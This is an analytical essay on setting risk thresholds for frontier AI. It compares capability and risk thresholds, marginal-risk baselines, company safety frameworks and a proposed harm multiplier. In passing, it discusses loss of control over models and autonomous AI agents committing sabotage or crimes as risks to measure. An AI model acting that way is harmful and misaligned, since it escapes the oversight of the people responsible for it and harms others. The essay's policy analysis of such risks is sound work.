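A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be, such as the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on a person's risk of death. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards, such as being able to help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. Marginal risk is the risk with an AI system minus the risk under a chosen baseline, and a developer could set a threshold for it too. The EU AI Act also uses computing power as a first filter, and treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk.

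Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), think risk thresholds are better in principle and capability thresholds are easier to use. A risk threshold stated in deaths or dollars applies directly to what society cares about, whereas an ability that looks alarming in a test may turn out to be harmless. A risk threshold also lets a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. And a company that sets its limit before estimating the risk can't decide afterwards that the estimate, whatever it is, is acceptable.

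But the estimates are poor, partly because there have been few incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know how people use their models while governments have the intelligence on who might attack. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. The company first chooses a risk threshold, then maps the steps by which a model could lead to harm and works out the level of ability at which the risk would pass that threshold. This level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on from then on.

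Even then, Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to be one consideration among several. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Alternatively, a company that crosses a risk threshold could have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. The second arrangement seems better because an outsider can check whether the company sent the notice. If the threshold is only one consideration, others can outweigh it. Koessler and colleagues expect these to include whether a competitor is about to release a similar model.

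Few people have proposed numbers. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, takes its criteria from a framework that suggests pairing a described event with a probability. One of its examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Another, explicitly fictional, requires a certain level of security once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The first example is specific enough to debate, but it is loose, since it allows such an attack about once a decade and doesn't limit how bad the damage may be.

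### What the companies' frameworks contain

For SaferAI's assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the reasoning behind all 780 scores. Overall results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The rest scored below 10%.

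The tolerances did not include probabilities. xAI set a severity of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company specified an acceptable probability for such an event, so on an F-N plot each would supply a value of N but no F. No company described how it chose its tolerance.

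These scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. SaferAI also helped write the framework of one company it assessed, G42. Neither problem casts much doubt on the finding about probabilities, because anyone can check whether a document contains a number.

Later frameworks still set no numerical limit on risk. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, drops that commitment. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that analyzes the risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Readers can follow the company's reasoning about absolute risk more closely than before, but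 they have no stated limit to compare it with. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees presenting the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

OpenAI came closer in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The company also estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and from loss of control over a model. It will deploy a model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", which it doesn't quantify. HSE's criterion for industrial sites starts at almost exactly the same death toll but also specifies a frequency, once in 5,000 years, which OpenAI's framework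 doesn't do.

Google DeepMind's framework has a vaguer threshold for AI speeding up AI research in version 3.0 (September 2025) than in version 2.0. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of enough acceleration to cross the threshold. Version 3.0 mentions only substantial acceleration over historical rates.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets them set their own risk thresholds. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by capability, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI wrote its new framework partly to meet these requirements. A model reaches the framework's middle tier for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A regulator can check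 whether OpenAI placed a model in the right tier, but can't tell from the tier what yearly chance of an attack the company would accept.

### Multiples of a baseline

AI developers already define thresholds for research speed as multiples of a human baseline. A model can reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research by doubling the rate of AI progress expected without significant help from AI. OpenAI has a threshold at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A limit on harm could also be a stated multiple of a fixed baseline, but the companies use marginal risk for harm.

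The two measures are easy to convert. If the baseline risk is B and the new risk is M times as high,

marginal risk = M × B − B = (M − 1) × B.

Koessler and colleagues want companies to state the increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. A harm multiplier has the same problem as a percentage, so it needs to be paired with a fixed limit on absolute harm.

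Choosing B is the larger problem. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines that AI companies could use: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. Suppose a new AI controller for the standard site would cause 0.033 expected deaths a year. The controllers already on the market cause somewhat fewer, and about five of the 10,000 residents die in accidents of all kinds each year.

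| Baseline | Expected deaths per year at the baseline | M for the new controller |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators at the same site | 0.0075 | 4.4 |
| The developer's previous controller | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| A rival's controller | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| All accidents among the residents before AI | 5 | 1.005 |

The last row compares the residents' total accident deaths with and without the new controller. All four values of M are correct, so a company that may choose its baseline can report whichever value it likes. Only the first row isolates the effect of a machine taking over the job.

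*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which of the two baselines they mean. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic mentions a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Both baselines are fixed, whereas a post-AI baseline rises with every dangerous release.

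If each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the risk after n releases can reach 1.1ⁿ times the original. A yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 1,000 could nearly double to 1.95 in 1,000 after seven releases, even though no company raised it by more than 10%. Five companies that each release two models a year would make seven releases in a little over eight months. A rule that capped risk at 1.5 times a fixed baseline (M = 1.5) would have stopped the fifth release.

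This assumes that each model replaces the last. If the older models stay in use and their risks add up, the total risk after seven releases is about 11.4 in 1,000. Williams and colleagues compare the gradual version to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

### Why companies compare themselves with rivals

Williams and colleagues count at least six companies that, by October 2025, referred to competitors' models in this way, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a catastrophe would not occur without the particular model being assessed, so a company that develops an equally dangerous model after a competitor has might never reach it.

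OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. To relax its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

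Anthropic gives the fullest defense of using marginal risk. It argues that if one developer paused to make its models safe while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Society cares about the total risk, so a sacrifice that leaves it unchanged or makes it worse protects nobody. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

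Relaxing safeguards may leave total harm unchanged for some kinds of harm but not others. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on a second model may achieve little. Williams and colleagues point out that this is true only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. The two models must also be no more useful together than either is alone. A company would need to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and companies find both hard to judge even for their own models.

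For accidents, the argument mostly fails. If a chatbot's bad health advice harms one user in a million, a second chatbot with the same fault and as many users doubles the number of people harmed. Loss of control is similar. If k developers each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the last one raises the total by

p × (1 − p)^(k − 1).

If three developers each independently have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third adds 0.98 percentage points to the total risk, which is almost its full 1%. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay that attacks the concept, supposes instead that each has an 80% chance. The third then adds only 3.2 points, because the first two already make catastrophe 96% likely. A rule based on marginal risk would therefore be most lenient when every developer is extremely dangerous.

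*Marginal risk is BS* calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the hypothetical example of a badly secured pathogen laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% a year. Few people would let it stay open just because other laboratories were equally careless. Williams and colleagues make the same point about an airline industry supplier that asks to cut its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. Courts may not accept the excuse either. If a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines and any two exposures would have caused the disease, each owner could argue that its dust made no difference, but in some jurisdictions all five would still be liable.

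A defender in the same comments replies that people work on advanced AI because they expect their presence to improve the odds of a good outcome, not because their marginal harm is small. That is a claim about benefits, and a company that relies on it should give evidence that its safety research or influence reduces the risk from others by more than its own models add.

The best case for marginal reasoning is therefore limited to misuse where a rival's model is a close substitute, and even there safeguards can weaken considerably. If every company followed OpenAI's rule of staying just above the worst rival, none would be the first to drop below that rival's level, but all of them could end up close to it. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies also count the systems they expect competitors to build, each could justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

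### What a multiple of human harm would add

A rule of "at most M times human harm" would keep the comparison that makes marginal risk attractive but use a fixed baseline. It would also require someone to state a value for M. GAMAB, the French rail rule, takes this approach with M = 1.

Applying it to a general-purpose model is harder, because the model has no single role. A regulator would have to define roles, such as giving medical advice or maintaining a company's software, and then measure the harm people cause in each. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose in *MARIA* to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody knows the correct answers for either. They note that organizations often treat a long-standing process as safe only by convention. This method could support a claim that a machine does no worse than the staff, but a claim about M also requires counting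 the staff's errors.

The human baseline suits some of the newer dangers well. OpenAI counts autonomous conduct as loss of control if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft when done by a person. Employees commit such crimes, and sabotage their employers, at low but measurable rates. A developer that gives AI agents the same access as its engineers could compare how often each group does these things. As at the standard site, M would have to apply to the yearly total, not to each action.

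A harm multiplier fits misuse less well, because a quantilizer's guarantee concerns what the system does, whereas a weapon built with a model's advice depends on someone else's decisions. The human comparison would be a chemist asked by a stranger for help with a nerve agent. Nearly all chemists would refuse, so the baseline would be close to zero and even a large M would permit very little. That result is reasonable, but nobody could measure the baseline precisely.

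Today's leading models also have no mathematically guaranteed upper bound on M. For them, M would be a target to test against, and rare failures are hard to measure.

### Who could set the number

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. The reasons apply equally to M. The people who bear the risk are often neither customers nor shareholders, and engineers have no special authority on some of the judgments involved, such as how much to value future generations. Stelling and colleagues found that companies almost never mentioned seeking outside or public guidance on how much risk to tolerate.

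Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Under the EU Code, each company first drafts a framework with its own criteria, which officials can then examine. A regulator who objects to the company's limit has to show that it is unreasonable. If the company were given a limit instead, it would have to show that it complies.

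In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation for the leading laboratories. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Officials would still need a standard for how much risk is too much before blocking training, and M could be part of that standard.

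The closest existing rule is Britain's requirement that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Parliament chose the principle, and ministers have to turn it into something engineers can test. The same division of labor would work for AI in other roles. Legislators would choose the human standard and roughly how far a machine may depart from it, regulators would turn that into a value for the harm multiplier M, developers would measure their systems, and independent evaluators would check the results.

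However, no national legislature can represent everyone at risk. Koessler and colleagues note that harm from a globally available model could occur anywhere, whereas American nuclear safety goals cover people within a certain distance of a plant. For catastrophic risks, a value of M chosen in one country would expose people elsewhere who had no say in it. This is a good argument for an international agreement on M, and for keeping M low until there is one.

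### AI risk estimates beside other industries' limits

Published estimates of catastrophic AI risk are far above the levels of risk that regulators accept in other fields. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year. If every such outcome killed everyone, each person's annual risk of death would be five times the British limit for the public, and the annual chance of everyone dying would be about 400 million times what the British criterion line permits when extended to the world population.

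Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which other industries' acceptable frequencies for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years. For the standard site, those limits would permit an M between 1 and 0.00001. Even this range is much smaller than the gap between the AI estimates and any of the limits.

Some people reject the comparison because the estimates are guesses. Engineers derive a reactor's accident rate from records of how its parts fail, but the researchers in the survey had no comparable records. Cohere leaves autonomous AI out of its framework because it says studies of such risks have limited "methodological maturity and transparency". Williams and colleagues take the risks seriously but also consider absolute risk hard to quantify, which is one reason they find marginal risk useful in general.

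Another objection is that AI's benefits are unlike those of a chemical plant. Maritime regulators used aviation to derive an acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits, measuring benefits by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may leave out much of the value of a scientific advance. They conclude that regulators may have to weigh AI's costs and benefits directly instead of copying another industry's limit.

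The survey and the British limit also differ in scale, since the survey concerned all AI and the limit applies to a single large plant. If the risk were divided equally among ten developers, each developer would expose each person to a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. This result reflects the weakness of a limit on individual risk more than the safety of AI, because each developer's chance of killing everyone would still be about 40 million times the extended criterion line.

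The objection about guesswork is fair, but it is enough on its own only if the survey's error is very large. If the median answer were 1,000 times too high, the risk to each person would fall to about 1 in 2 million a year, which British regulators would call broadly acceptable. The chance of extinction would still be about 500 times the limit set by the asteroid test, the most permissive of the extinction limits considered earlier. The median would have to be about 500,000 times too high for the risk to pass that test without the argument from benefits.
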